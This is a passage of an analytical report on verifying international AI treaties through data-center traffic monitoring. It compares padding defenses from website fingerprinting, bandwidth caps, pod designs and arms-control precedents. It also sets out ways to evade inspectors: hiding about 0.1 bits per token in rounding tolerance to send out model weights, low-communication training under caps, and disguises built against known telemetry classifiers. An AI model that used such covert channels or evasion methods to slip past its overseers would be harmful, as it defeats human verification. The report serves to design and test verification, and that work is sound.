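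On an unlisted link, the inspector is worse off than an eavesdropper, who at least records the shape of the traffic. Even a known link can go unmonitored. Many of the fastest links inside a rack are copper, which an inspector cannot split passively as he can an optical fibre. Tapping them would require modified switches or signal-boosting chips and the help of their manufacturers, and production would be at least a year away. Google's chip groups can each contain more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya's tap study notes that a frontier training run could finish inside one group without crossing a tap placed between groups. Better classifiers would not solve this, since there would be no trace to classify. The inspector would have to rely on links to storage and the outside, or on meters.

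Recomputation has a further weakness, because AI chips do not always reproduce an output exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can vary slightly with the order of addition, and a small difference may change which token the model chooses. If the inspector tolerates such differences, the operator can use that tolerance to hide information in its answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token. On a fully occupied site with 200,000 chips, that is about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They call this a worst case, since it assumes that the operator controls every answer.

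Cankaya's system overview proposes removing the tolerance by making the operator record everything that affects rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the work is divided among chips and how many requests are processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment during serving, so the extra record would be small. Cankaya has built a program that reproduces the rounding of one small model, but describes it as an unoptimised proof of concept. Until exact replay works on large systems, the inspector will sometimes have to judge whether a mismatch is ordinary rounding or a sign of cheating. That is again a statistical judgement, but the operator has told him what the job was supposed to be, so he has one specific claim to test.

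## How padding hides a web page and where it fails

Web researchers have tried four main kinds of padding, all of which cost bandwidth, time or both. A small example shows how they differ.

Suppose a browser loading page A sends one cell to request the text and receives three. It pauses while it works out which pictures the page needs, then sends two more cells and receives six. For page B, the browser sends one cell, receives five, pauses, then sends one more and receives four. The table shows what an observer might record.

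| Padding | Page A | Page B | Cells (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 out, 3 in, pause, 2 out, 6 in | 1 out, 5 in, pause, 1 out, 4 in | 12 / 11 |
| Random dummies | 1 out, 5 in, pause, 3 out, 7 in | 2 out, 6 in, pause, 1 out, 6 in | 16 / 15 |
| Gap filling | 1 out, 3 in, 4 dummies, 2 out, 6 in | 1 out, 5 in, 3 dummies, 1 out, 4 in | 16 / 14 |
| Constant rate | 15 in and 5 out, evenly spaced | 15 in and 5 out, evenly spaced | 20 / 20 |
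| Shared pattern | 1 out, 5 in, pause, 2 out, 6 in | 1 out, 5 in, pause, 2 out, 6 in | 14 / 14 |

Random padding obscures the trace with dummy cells placed differently on each visit. FRONT, a well-known defense of this kind, concentrates them near the start of the page load. Gap filling, as in WTF-PAD, puts dummy cells in the pauses between bursts so the observer cannot easily see where one burst ends and the next begins. Neither method delays real cells, so pages load about as fast as before. But the two pages still produce different traces, and the observer can train a classifier on padded examples.

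In the constant-rate row, one cell arrives at every tick of a clock and one leaves at every third tick, whether or not there is real data to send. The software continues until the incoming and outgoing counts are both multiples of five. Pages A and B then form an anonymity set, which is a group of activities that the observer cannot tell apart.

A shared pattern achieves the same result with fewer dummies by taking the larger of the two pages' counts for each burst. Somebody must first collect traces of the pages and work out the pattern. *Lightening the Load* (Khajavi and Wang, 2025) points out that a page outside the collection has no pattern to follow, and ordinary browsing covers far more pages than anyone could collect.

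### Why cheap padding failed

Packets vary in size on ordinary encrypted connections, unlike on Tor, and many early defenses tried to hide little besides packet size. Dyer, Coull and colleagues tested nine of these defenses in *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (2012), using recorded visits to 775 web pages through an encrypted tunnel. In their main comparison, they repeatedly picked 128 pages at random, trained classifiers on 16 padded loads of each page and tested the classifiers on four more loads of each.

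Without padding, the strongest of the existing classifiers picked the right page 97% of the time. Padding every packet to the maximum size of 1,500 bytes added 58% to the traffic but only reduced accuracy to 90%. The most effective of the nine defenses gave each page the packet sizes of another page. It added 67% to the traffic, and the classifier was still right 82% of the time. In an earlier experiment by Liberatore and Levine, padding to the maximum size cut the accuracy of one attack from 98% to 7%, but that attack depended on packet sizes, and an observer can use other information.

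To find out what the padding left visible, Dyer and colleagues built classifiers that ignored the sizes of individual packets. One used only the total time of the visit. Against the best padding, it was right 82% of the time when choosing between two pages and 9% of the time when choosing among 128, compared with 0.7% for a random guess among 128. Another used only the total number of bytes in each direction and scored 98% and 41% on the same two tests.

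They also measured bursts, where a burst is all the data that travels in one direction before the direction changes. If the browser sends 100 bytes, receives packets of 1,500 and 100 bytes, and then sends packets of 200 and 300 bytes, the bursts are 100, 1,600 and 500 bytes. Bursts tend to match the individual files on a page, so they survive changes to the packets that carry them. A simple classifier that used total time, total bytes and bursts picked the right page from 128 candidates 80% of the time, about as often as the much more complicated one that also used packet sizes.

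These totals still distinguished pages because the padding was small compared with the differences between pages. If one page needs twice as many packets as another, it still needs about twice as many after padding. Random padding didn't help much either. Adding a new random amount to every packet left accuracy at 95%, since the random amounts average out over hundreds of packets. Using one random amount for a whole visit worked slightly better, lowering accuracy to 91%.

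Loading a second page in the background as a decoy hides more. But *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues, 2014) found that this hid the total loading time in only about half of cases, when the decoy took longer to load than the real page.

Newer defenses based on dummy packets have had the same problem. For *Beyond a Single Perspective*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected about 1,000 traces for each of 95 websites and randomly applied WTF-PAD, FRONT or Walkie-Talkie (which makes pairs of sites look alike) to each trace. Classifiers that used only the sequence of packet directions identified between 32% and 70% of the traces. Two that also used the packets' timestamps identified about 90%, and the three best, which summarised the traffic over stretches of time, about 95%.

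Deng and colleagues explain that dummy packets badly disrupt the sequence of packet directions but affect timing much less, and that counting packets within fixed time windows smooths out much of the remaining disturbance. These figures come from laboratory tests, and the same classifiers did much worse when the websites had changed since training. Laboratory tests are still a fair way to compare defenses with one another, and the low-overhead defenses do badly in them.

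### Tamaraw and what it costs

Dyer and colleagues concluded that a defense would have to hide total time, total bytes and bursts, and that it could not do this efficiently. They tested the idea with BuFLO, a deliberately inefficient design that sends packets of one size at fixed intervals for at least a minimum time. If a page takes longer than the minimum, BuFLO stops when the page is complete, which reveals the length of the visit. In such cases, classifiers still identified 27% of visits among 128 pages. Dyer and colleagues estimated that reducing this to 5% would require more than 400% extra bandwidth.

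Tamaraw, which Cai and colleagues introduced in a 2014 paper, is a more careful version of BuFLO. It sends outgoing traffic at a slower rate than incoming traffic, because browsers send much less than they receive, and it rounds up the length of every visit. With one of the paper's settings, it works as follows.

1. The user's software sends one cell every 0.04 seconds, and a cooperating relay sends one back every 0.012 seconds.
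2. If real data is waiting, it goes into the next slot. Otherwise, the slot carries a dummy.
3. When the page is complete, each side keeps sending dummies until the number of cells in its direction reaches a multiple of *L*, here 100.

The table shows this calculation for two invented pages. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that incoming data is always waiting, so no incoming slot is wasted before the page is complete.

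| | Short page | Long page |
|---|---|---|
| Real cells | 150 in, 20 out | 2,950 in, 250 out |
| Load time without padding | 1.5 s | 15 s |
| Load time with Tamaraw | 150 × 0.012 = 1.8 s | 2,950 × 0.012 = 35.4 s |
| Outgoing slots in that time | 45 | 885 |
| Cells after rounding up | 200 in, 100 out | 3,000 in, 900 out |
| Dummy cells | 130 | 700 |
| Extra bandwidth | 130 / 170 = 76% | 700 / 3,200 = 22% |
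| Extra load time | 20% | 136% |

The rounding makes the short page use a lot of extra bandwidth for its size. The overhead for the long page is mostly extra time, because the fixed rate is slower than the connection could manage. On real traces from 95 websites, Khajavi and Wang measured an average of 106% extra bandwidth and 53% extra time at these settings.

With this padding, the observer learns only the rounded length in each direction. Another short page with 180 incoming and 30 outgoing cells would also be padded to 200 and 100, so the observer could not tell it from the short page in the table. A larger *L* gives more pages the same rounded lengths but requires more padding. With *L* = 1,000, the short page would need 2,000 cells to deliver 170 real ones.

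Tamaraw's protection is easier to trust than that of lower-overhead defenses because it does not depend on the quality of today's classifiers. Cai and colleagues evaluated it against an ideal observer, who can tell two websites apart unless they produce exactly the same trace. In a closed world of 800 websites, this observer would be right at most 3.4% of the time against Tamaraw, compared with 41.5% against BuFLO, when each defense used 199% extra bandwidth. A stronger Tamaraw setting with 687% extra bandwidth reduced the observer's success rate to 0.4%.

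Some of this overhead is unavoidable. Cai and colleagues calculated the minimum for a weak observer who sees only the total size of a visit. The defense divides *n* equally popular pages into *k* groups and pads every page to the size of the largest in its group. The observer can tell only which group a page belongs to, so his best guess is right *k*/*n* of the time. For example, loading four pages of 1, 2, 9 and 10 megabytes once each takes 22 megabytes without padding. If the defense groups the two small pages together and the two large ones together, it sends 24 megabytes, or 9% more, and the observer is right half the time. If it puts all four in one group, it sends 40 megabytes, or 82% more, and he is right a quarter of the time.

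Tamaraw's extra bandwidth was 31 times the minimum needed for the same protection at its 199% setting, and about seven times the minimum at its 687% setting. However, the minimum assumes that the designer knows every page in advance and that each page has a fixed size, so a practical defense may never get close to it.

### Who else is in the anonymity set

The number of traces that look alike does not by itself determine how safe the user is. Suppose ten recorded page loads all produce the same padded trace. If they come from ten different pages, the observer has one chance in ten of guessing the right one. If six of them come from the same page, he names that page and is right 60% of the time. Khajavi and Wang express this as a ratio:

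observer's best success rate = (loads from the most common page in the set) / (all loads in the set).

A good anonymity set therefore needs diversity as well as size. Adaptive Tamaraw is a defense that tries to build such sets while reducing Tamaraw's overhead. The designer first sorts each page's recorded loads into typical patterns, because the same page can load differently depending on its advertisements or the user's country. He then groups the patterns into anonymity sets of at least *k* patterns, which should come from several pages, and picks a pair of sending rates for each set to lower the overhead.

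When the user opens a page, the software starts at ordinary Tamaraw rates, without identifying the page. At fixed times, a classifier tries to match the traffic so far to one of the sets. If it finds a match, the software switches to that set's rates for the rest of the load. In tests, the classifier matched the traffic to the right set 81% of the time, to no set 10% of the time and to a wrong set 9% of the time.

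An observer can see the switch and could identify the set about 96% of the time from when the switch happened and which rates followed. Khajavi and Wang allow for this by calculating their bound as if he always knew the set. He still has to guess among the pages in the set that have the same rounded length.

The bound depends on the settings. With at least two patterns per set and *L* = 100, an observer could be right up to about 75% of the time. At strong settings, the bound falls below 30%, and with 30 patterns per set and *L* = 1,000 it is below 17%. In a test with seven patterns per set and *L* = 100, the bound was between 35% and 43%, depending on the sending rates. The best of four modern classifiers came within two to five percentage points of it, so the bound is a realistic estimate of the danger as well as a guarantee.

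Adaptive Tamaraw saves the most when its protection is weakest. With *L* = 1,000 and only two patterns per set, it reduced extra bandwidth from 258% to 223% and extra time from 199% to 135%. With 30 patterns per set, extra bandwidth was 248% and extra time was 150%, so strong protection still meant sending about three and a half times as much data as without padding. For pages outside the designer's collection, the savings shrank to a few percentage points of bandwidth.

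Knowing the whole trace in advance lowers the overhead of grouping, but that knowledge is hard to get. Walkie-Talkie's proven bound depends on it. A randomised version works without it but loses the bound. Khajavi and Wang list a published attack on Walkie-Talkie that is right 94% of the time, while the strongest published attack they list on ordinary Tamaraw is right 25% of the time.

All these bounds are averages over many visits to many pages. A page of unusual length may have a rounded length that no other page shares, so an observer would recognise it every time, even if the average was low. Each bound also applies to a single page load.

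### What happens over many visits

People who visit a website usually open several of its pages. In *Stop, Don’t Click Here Anymore*, Mitseva and Panchenko (2024) tested how much this helps an observer who wants to know which of 100 websites someone is using. For each page load, a classifier assigns every website a probability. The method that worked best for most classifiers multiplies these probabilities across page loads and picks the website with the highest product. Multiplying can make the right website stand out even if each page load gives it only a slightly higher probability than the others.

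The classifiers were trained on some of each website's pages and tested on others, so the observer had never seen the pages the user opened.

| Defense | Accuracy after 1 page | After 3 pages | After 9 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD | 90.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| FRONT | 67.0% | 96.9% | 100% |
| RegulaTor | 17.2% | 38.3% | 64.9% |
| CS-BuFLO | 10.9% | 23.3% | 56.0% |
| Tamaraw | 4.6% | 9.9% | 18.9% |

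CS-BuFLO is a variant of BuFLO that adjusts to network congestion, and RegulaTor reshapes only the most revealing parts of a trace. Both look fairly strong after one page and much weaker after nine. Tamaraw remained the best of the five, but the observer's accuracy against it quadrupled between one page and nine. The table's figures are for an observer who knows which page loads belong to the same website. Without padding, the observer's best method still identified the right website 93% of the time when three of the nine pages came from other websites.

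There is a general mathematical reason for this. Suppose an observer has to decide whether traffic comes from a harmless activity or from the one he is looking for. Let *P* be the probability distribution of the traffic from the harmless activity, and *Q* the distribution for the other. Any test amounts to choosing a set *A* of recordings that the observer will treat as suspicious. His false-alarm rate is *P*(*A*), the chance that harmless traffic falls in the set. His miss rate is 1 − *Q*(*A*). Together they come to

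false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − [*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)].

The largest value the bracket can take, over every possible choice of *A*, is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. So for any test, however clever,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance.

An observer who ignores the traffic and always raises the alarm has a false-alarm rate of 1 and a miss rate of 0, which also add up to 1. If padding keeps the distance near 0, an observer who does analyze the traffic can't get that sum much below 1.

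Now suppose he watches for *n* windows of time instead of one. A convenient measure here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over traffic from *P*, of the logarithm of how much more likely that traffic is under *P* than under *Q*. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the windows are independent, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add, so *n* windows with a divergence of *e* each have a total divergence of *ne*. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. For *n* windows, this gives

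total variation distance ≤ √(*ne*/2).

With *e* = 0.001, the two activities are almost indistinguishable in any one window. The next table shows how this changes as windows accumulate. The last column gives the exact distance in a simple case. Each window has one reading, which follows a bell curve, and the two activities' averages differ by about 4.5% of a standard deviation, which produces the same divergence of 0.001.

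| Windows | Ceiling on the distance | Least possible sum of the two error rates | Exact distance in the bell-curve case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 1 (no limit) | 0 | 0.97 |

The ceiling guarantees the hider a limit on how well any observer can do. Once it reaches 1, after 2,000 windows in this example, it no longer guarantees any protection, but this does not prove that an observer can recognise the activity. He would still need to know both distributions well enough to choose a good test. Real windows are also rarely independent. If traffic in one minute closely resembles traffic in the minute before, he may learn much less from a thousand minutes than from a thousand independent observations. The danger can still be real, because in the bell-curve case the best test does become nearly perfect.

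If the padded traffic is the same for both activities, *e* is 0 and an observer can't tell them apart, however long they watch. Tamaraw achieves this for two page loads with the same rounded lengths. But websites differ in their mix of page lengths, so an observer can still learn something from a series of visits.

A long training run gives an observer far more windows than a page load does. At one window per minute, a three-month run gives about 130,000. If the windows are independent, the hider would have to cut the divergence in each one from the example's 0.001 to less than one millionth to keep the ceiling at 0.22 for the whole run.

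## Which padding lessons carry over to a data center and which reverse

Web researchers such as Dyer and colleagues found that hiding the fine detail of traffic helps little while the totals stay visible. This lesson carries over to a data center and probably holds more strongly there, because training and serving differ in volume far more than two web pages usually do.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's small-scale hardware test from July 2026 supports this. Their two nodes, with four Nvidia A100 chips in total, exchanged about 1 gigabyte per second during training and about 10 kilobytes per second when serving text. Traffic reached 2 to 3 gigabytes per second in other runs, which trained the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and a second language model.

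They then imitated a cheater trying to hide training by reducing network traffic. They used DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), in which each node trains its own copy of the model for a few hundred steps without contacting the others. The nodes then average their weight changes and continue from the result. With one exchange every 500 steps, total traffic between the nodes fell about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The traffic also changed from a steady stream to occasional spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, with silence between them.

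An alarm set at 1 megabyte per second still caught the run easily. Counting the total bytes sent would also have revealed it, since text serving at 10 kilobytes per second would need almost four months to send 100 gigabytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin had a second alarm that triggered above 2 gigabytes in an hour, and they consider volume more reliable than speed. Their monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, so the speed alarm could miss a short burst, but the burst would still count towards the hourly total. Counting over fixed intervals also helped the classifiers that Deng and colleagues tested on the web.

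The experiment supports the general lesson better than it supports these particular thresholds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose the thresholds partly by eye from graphs of their own runs, so those runs were likely to fall on the right side of them. The cluster was also tiny, and an operator could easily have spoofed the software monitor, which read only the main network card and the connections inside each node. The tests did not cover reinforcement learning or methods that adjust only a small fraction of the weights, and either might produce totals much closer to those of serving.

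### Cheap bandwidth, but in the wrong direction

The lesson about padding overhead reverses in a data center, which favours the operator. On Tor, every dummy cell uses capacity that volunteers provide, and a strong defense such as Tamaraw roughly doubles the traffic. In a data center wired for training, the capacity already exists and sits mostly idle while the chips serve customers. Text serving in the July experiment used less than a millionth of the 100-gigabit link. Padding that traffic to match training at 1 gigabyte per second would multiply its volume a hundred thousand times but still fill only 8% of the link. An inspector should therefore not rely on the finding that strong padding has too much overhead for web users.

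Padding can only add traffic, and an operator hiding a forbidden training run already has too much. On the web, a defense can hide a large page by padding small pages to the same size. To hide training this way, the operator would have to add dummy traffic to all its legitimate serving until it matched the level of training, and keep this up for months. That could work if the inspector accepted heavy, unexplained traffic. If the parties had agreed that serving should produce little traffic, the dummy traffic would itself trigger an alarm.

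So a cheat under such an agreement has to send less, which means changing how it trains. This takes extra chip time or lowers the model's quality, rather than using extra bandwidth. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart estimate how much less it could send when training a model with 405 billion weights on pods of 128 chips, where a pod is a group of chips with fast links inside and slow ones outside. Ordinary training needs about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, roughly 1.5 million times the 85 kilobytes per second needed to serve text. They then suppose that the operator exchanges gradients a hundredth as often and compresses them a hundredfold, which reduces training traffic to 13.1 megabytes per second, about 150 times the serving rate.

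The evidence for such savings comes from small models. Scher and Thiergart cite one experiment in which DiLoCo matched ordinary training with 500 steps between exchanges, on a model with 150 million weights. Another team, using a model with 1.1 billion weights, got slightly worse results than ordinary training at 125 steps and worse still at 500. The hundredfold compression comes from fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, and might not work when training one from scratch. Scher and Thiergart doubt that future methods will close the gap entirely. Still, a factor of 150 leaves much less room for error than 1.5 million, and an inspector can rely on the larger figure only if the cheat trains in the ordinary way.

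### What a bandwidth cap does to a training run

An inspector can also limit the traffic instead of interpreting it. If every pod's outside link is too slow for training, the inspector does not need a classifier to determine what each pod is doing.

Consider DeepSeek-R1, whose gradients come to about 1.34 terabytes per step, and a cap of 1 gigabit per second. The time needed to send one set of gradients is

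(1.34 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte) / (10^9 bits per second) ≈ 10,700 seconds,

or about three hours. Without the cap, the whole step might take ten seconds. A run of 100,000 steps would take 12 days without the cap and about 34 years with it.

A cheat could respond with low-communication training. The table repeats the calculation for two versions of this training, and for a much stricter cap of 1 megabit per second, which Scher and Thiergart suggest as an illustration. The calculations assume, in the cheat's favour, that a pod can hold a full copy of the model, that the pods keep computing while they exchange data, and that less frequent exchanges and compression do the model no harm.

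| Training method | Data per exchange | Computing time between exchanges | Slowdown at 1 gigabit per second | Slowdown at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 1.34 TB | 10 s | about 1,070 times | about 1,070,000 times |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 1.34 TB | 5,000 s | about 2 times | about 2,150 times |
| Exchange every 100 steps, with hundredfold compression | 13.4 GB | 1,000 s | none | about 107 times |

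The three-hour figure is correct but misleading on its own. A cap of 1 gigabit per second would ruin ordinary training but might hardly slow a low-communication run of the same model. The stricter cap slows even the run that communicates least by a factor of about 100, roughly what Scher and Thiergart were aiming for. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 megabyte (8 megabits) per second lies between the two caps.

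A strict cap also hinders legitimate work. At 1 megabit per second, loading a model with 405 billion weights onto a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would let the operator open a fast connection occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. A cheating operator might use that connection to exchange gradients, but at ten seconds per step it would have to train for over 17,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in the experiments. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading models through a server that the inspector trusts, which could check that the incoming data are a permitted model. They also point out that a model load travels in one direction, while training sends data both ways.

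A cap on links between pods cannot stop training that fits inside one pod, or the inference that makes up most of reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart worry that a cap would also not affect most of the work if developers came to spend most of their computation on generating synthetic training data with an existing model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a forum post on verification measures, argues that bandwidth limits would not necessarily slow AI research if developers already had AI that could invent new algorithms quickly.

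### Lucid Computing's shaping design

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* combines a traffic cap with several other restrictions. It proposes dividing a data center into pods just large enough to serve the largest permitted model. Its example is a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that serves a model with 6 trillion weights. A device at the edge of each pod limits traffic to 1 gigabit per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router assigns every incoming request to a random pod, and pods cannot contact one another directly. Pods may only answer requests, so an AI agent's web searches have to run through software outside the pods. The inspector does not read the traffic or see the weights, but cameras and inspections have to confirm that nobody has added a connection.

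Lucid estimates that training a model ten times larger on these pods would take at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long.

1. Training a model with 60 trillion weights requires about 480 terabytes of memory, on assumptions generous to the cheat. A pod has about 30 terabytes of fast memory, so the operator must divide the model into at least 16 stages and put them on different pods.
2. Each token passes through all the stages and back, which makes 30 crossings between pods. At about 8 kilobytes per crossing, after fourfold compression, that is about 250 kilobytes per token.
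3. The router chooses pods at random, and only about one pod in 16 holds the stage that needs the data. On average the operator has to send everything 16 times, or about 3.9 megabytes per token.
4. At the capped rate of 125 megabytes per second, a pod can process about 32 tokens per second. Without the restrictions it could process 12,000, about 375 times as many.

This estimate is untested and comes from Lucid, the company that proposes the design. Lucid had an AI model produce the analysis and says it has neither built the system nor let anyone attack it. Lucid's central estimates are higher, between 1,000 and 10,000. But the bound falls to about 140 if the cheat can compress the data further and train an unusually narrow model, which nobody has shown to work at this scale. It falls to about 25 if the operator can choose which pods sit behind which router, because the operator could then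 group pods with the same stage and the random choice would no longer matter. Lucid therefore wants auditors to control the assignment and reshuffle it regularly.

The bound also applies only to models larger than the pods are meant to serve. Lucid excludes training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a single pod. It claims that the cap and router would still stop smaller runs from spreading efficiently over many pods, but the figures for DeepSeek-R1 cast doubt on this. By Lucid's memory estimates, one pod could hold everything needed to train a model of that size, and a cap of 1 gigabit per second would then do little against low-communication training. The design looks much better suited to enforcing a rule against models larger than today's than a rule against all large training runs.

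### Who decides what normal traffic looks like

Protection on the web depends on how many other pages look the same after padding, and this carries over too. In a data center, the cheat's anonymity set is the permitted workloads that resemble the forbidden one. A pod that exchanges 50 megabytes per second stands out among pods that serve text, but perhaps not among pods that handle images all day.

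If all pods share a bandwidth cap high enough for the most demanding workload, the others have spare bandwidth that a forbidden run could use. Lucid estimates that a pod serving only text would take in at most 5 to 6 megabytes per second, even with generous allowances, while one serving image-heavy requests might take in 30 to 60. It set the same cap for all pods at about twice the higher figure. Every slowdown in its analysis grows as the cap shrinks, so cutting a text-only pod's cap to a tenth would make the same forbidden run ten times slower.

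Parties to a treaty can shape the anonymity set by deciding which workloads may run on which chips and keeping the permitted traffic low, whereas neither a Tor user nor an eavesdropper can decide what other websites look like. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many pods to text and watching more closely the few that handle images or video. Other uses would need the same treatment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test research experiments or weather simulation, and either might legitimately need heavy traffic.

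The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II), signed in 1979 but never brought into force, offers a precedent from arms control. Some missiles carry several warheads that can each strike a different target, and a launcher for such a missile may look the same as a launcher for an ordinary one. SALT II resolved this doubt against the owner. If either side had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted towards the limit. The treaty also required the Soviet Union to alter 31 bombers that it used as tankers, so that the United States could see they were unable to carry out a bomber's mission. A data-center treaty could likewise count any pod with links fast enough for training as a training pod, whatever the operator said it was doing. The operator would then have a reason to make its serving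 pods look different from training pods.

### When a treaty forbids concealment

A Tor user can pad traffic without the eavesdropper's permission, but a treaty can forbid a data center operator to pad. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to restrict the encryption of missile telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. A rival who intercepts unencrypted telemetry can learn about the missile's performance.

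The two states tightened the rules in stages. Their 1972 Interim Agreement, as reproduced by the National Academies, banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification by "national technical means" (a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts). The ban did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. SALT II applied the ban to testing. Each side could encrypt its telemetry, except "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

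START I, the arms-reduction treaty that the two states signed in 1991, left less to interpretation. It banned the encryption of telemetry from ballistic missile tests, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The telemetry protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), also required the testing side to describe the format and encoding of the broadcast within 65 days of each flight, including the number of bits per word and frames per second. These duties ended with the treaty on December 5, 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

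A rule on padding could follow either SALT II or START I, but the two would lead to different disputes. A rule like SALT II's would allow padding unless it impeded verification. The parties could then argue indefinitely over whether a particular stream of dummy traffic did so, and the inspector would have trouble proving it because he could not see whether the stream hid anything. A rule like START I's would ban dummy traffic on certain links. Any padding on those links would be a violation, so the inspector would not have to show that it hid a training run.

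An inspector would struggle to enforce a ban on padding, because encrypted dummy packets look just like encrypted data. The ban would do little unless the operator had to account for its traffic, much as the missile-testing states had to explain their signals. It would give a state training a forbidden model a second thing to hide, though such a state may not care about breaking one more rule. An operator caught padding could also no longer offer an innocent explanation.

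### Why honest operators pad too

An AI company that disguises its traffic to customers sometimes does so for an innocent reason. It has good reason to, because that traffic can reveal what customers are asking about. Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time as the model writes it. Ordinary web encryption hides the words but adds only a fixed amount to each piece, so the sizes of the encrypted packets still follow the lengths of the pieces.

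McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed in *Whisper Leak* that an eavesdropper can identify the topic of a conversation with a language model from the size and timing of the encrypted packets. The attack resembles website fingerprinting but identifies topics instead of websites. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, repeating each 100 times, and mixed them with more than 11,000 questions on other subjects. They then trained classifiers on the packet data. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

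Several companies responded with padding. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account of the work, reports that OpenAI began adding random text of varying length to each piece of an answer, and that Microsoft's Azure cloud then did the same. Mistral, a French AI company, added a field with a similar effect, and xAI also introduced protections. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on Azure, but McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses and concluded that none protects completely. CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side-channel on encrypted LLM traffic* reports that random padding lowered the classifiers' score by only about 4.5 percentage points. Sending several tokens at once worked well for some models but hardly at all for GPT-4o-mini. Adding fake packets helped, but used up to three times the bandwidth.

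An inspector who finds padding on the line to customers therefore learns almost nothing about whether the operator is cheating. Banning it would expose customers to eavesdroppers again, so a treaty would do better to allow padding there and forbid it on the links between pods. Even then, customer traffic can pass through the same meter as traffic between pods. Image serving in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment peaked at 700 kilobytes per second, safely below their alarm threshold. If an operator padded that traffic to three times its size to protect users, it would reach 2.1 megabytes per second and set off the alarm even though nothing was being trained. The simplest remedy is to add the padding after the answers have left the pod and passed the meter.

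## Who knows the other side's method and who adapts last

In a contest between hiding and detection, the side that chooses its method second, knowing the other's, usually has the advantage. WTF-PAD, a web defense that fills pauses with dummy cells, shows how large that advantage can be. *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (Juarez, Imani and colleagues, 2015) found that it cut the accuracy of the best attack then known from 91% to 20%. *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018) then introduced a neural network that was right more than 90% of the time in a closed world despite the same padding. In an open world, the padding reduced the share of visits to monitored sites that the network found from 94% to 68%.

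The eavesdropper usually adapts last, because Tor's software is public and he can retrain his classifier on padded traces. *Mockingbird* (Rahman, Imani and colleagues, 2019) points out that this reverses the usual situation with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The classifier is normally fixed, so the person altering the input can keep adjusting it until the classifier errs. An eavesdropper, however, can generate altered traces himself and train his classifier to recognise them. A standard technique for making adversarial examples failed against a classifier retrained this way. The Mockingbird defense makes many random choices so that its altered traces follow no consistent pattern. It held a retrained classifier to between 42% and 58% accuracy, with 58% extra bandwidth.

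*A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2021) describes padding that depends on a secret key. An eavesdropper who had the source code and trained on traces made with many random keys gained only a little accuracy. Cryptographers likewise assume that the enemy knows the method, and they keep only the key secret.

Cui and colleagues warn that researchers test most web defenses against classifiers that do not adapt, which can make the defenses look much stronger than they are. *TrapFlow* (2024) is an exception because its tests include an eavesdropper who knows how many dummy cells and bursts the defense adds. Readers who borrow a figure from this literature may want to check first whether the eavesdropper had retrained.

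### When the operator knows the test

A treaty can reverse the order so that the operator adapts last. The two states have to agree on what the inspector may install and what counts as a violation, and the operator can then plan around the agreed test. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) assumes that the inspector tells the other side his procedures.

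In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) studied what happens when each side adapts to the other. They recorded about 1,400 runs of training, serving and other work on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier used nine readings that the chips report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they designed disguises that exploited the current classifier's weaknesses and retrained the classifier on them. In the last round, the hider could study the classifier's internal workings (white-box access). To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they repeatedly left one family of disguises out of its training.

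The classifier was 98.2% accurate overall and caught 43% to 87% of unfamiliar workloads designed with knowledge of how it works. These results apply only if the inspector can trust the readings, which requires counters that the operator cannot alter, a signed channel to the inspector and protection for the monitoring software. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a follow-up project that uses separate sensors instead of the chips' own counters.

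Rahman and Tajdari call the white-box case "a disaster scenario for governance" and equate it with a developer infiltrating the agency and stealing the classifier. That description suits a cloud company, which never has to show customers how it classifies their work. But there is a strong argument that white-box access is the normal case between rival states.

1. Neither state trusts the other, so neither will accept a verdict from a test it cannot examine.
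2. A state that can examine the test learns how the classifier works.
3. The operator either belongs to that state or can get its help, so the operator can learn this too.
4. The operator therefore has full knowledge without stealing anything, and negotiators should judge a test on that assumption.

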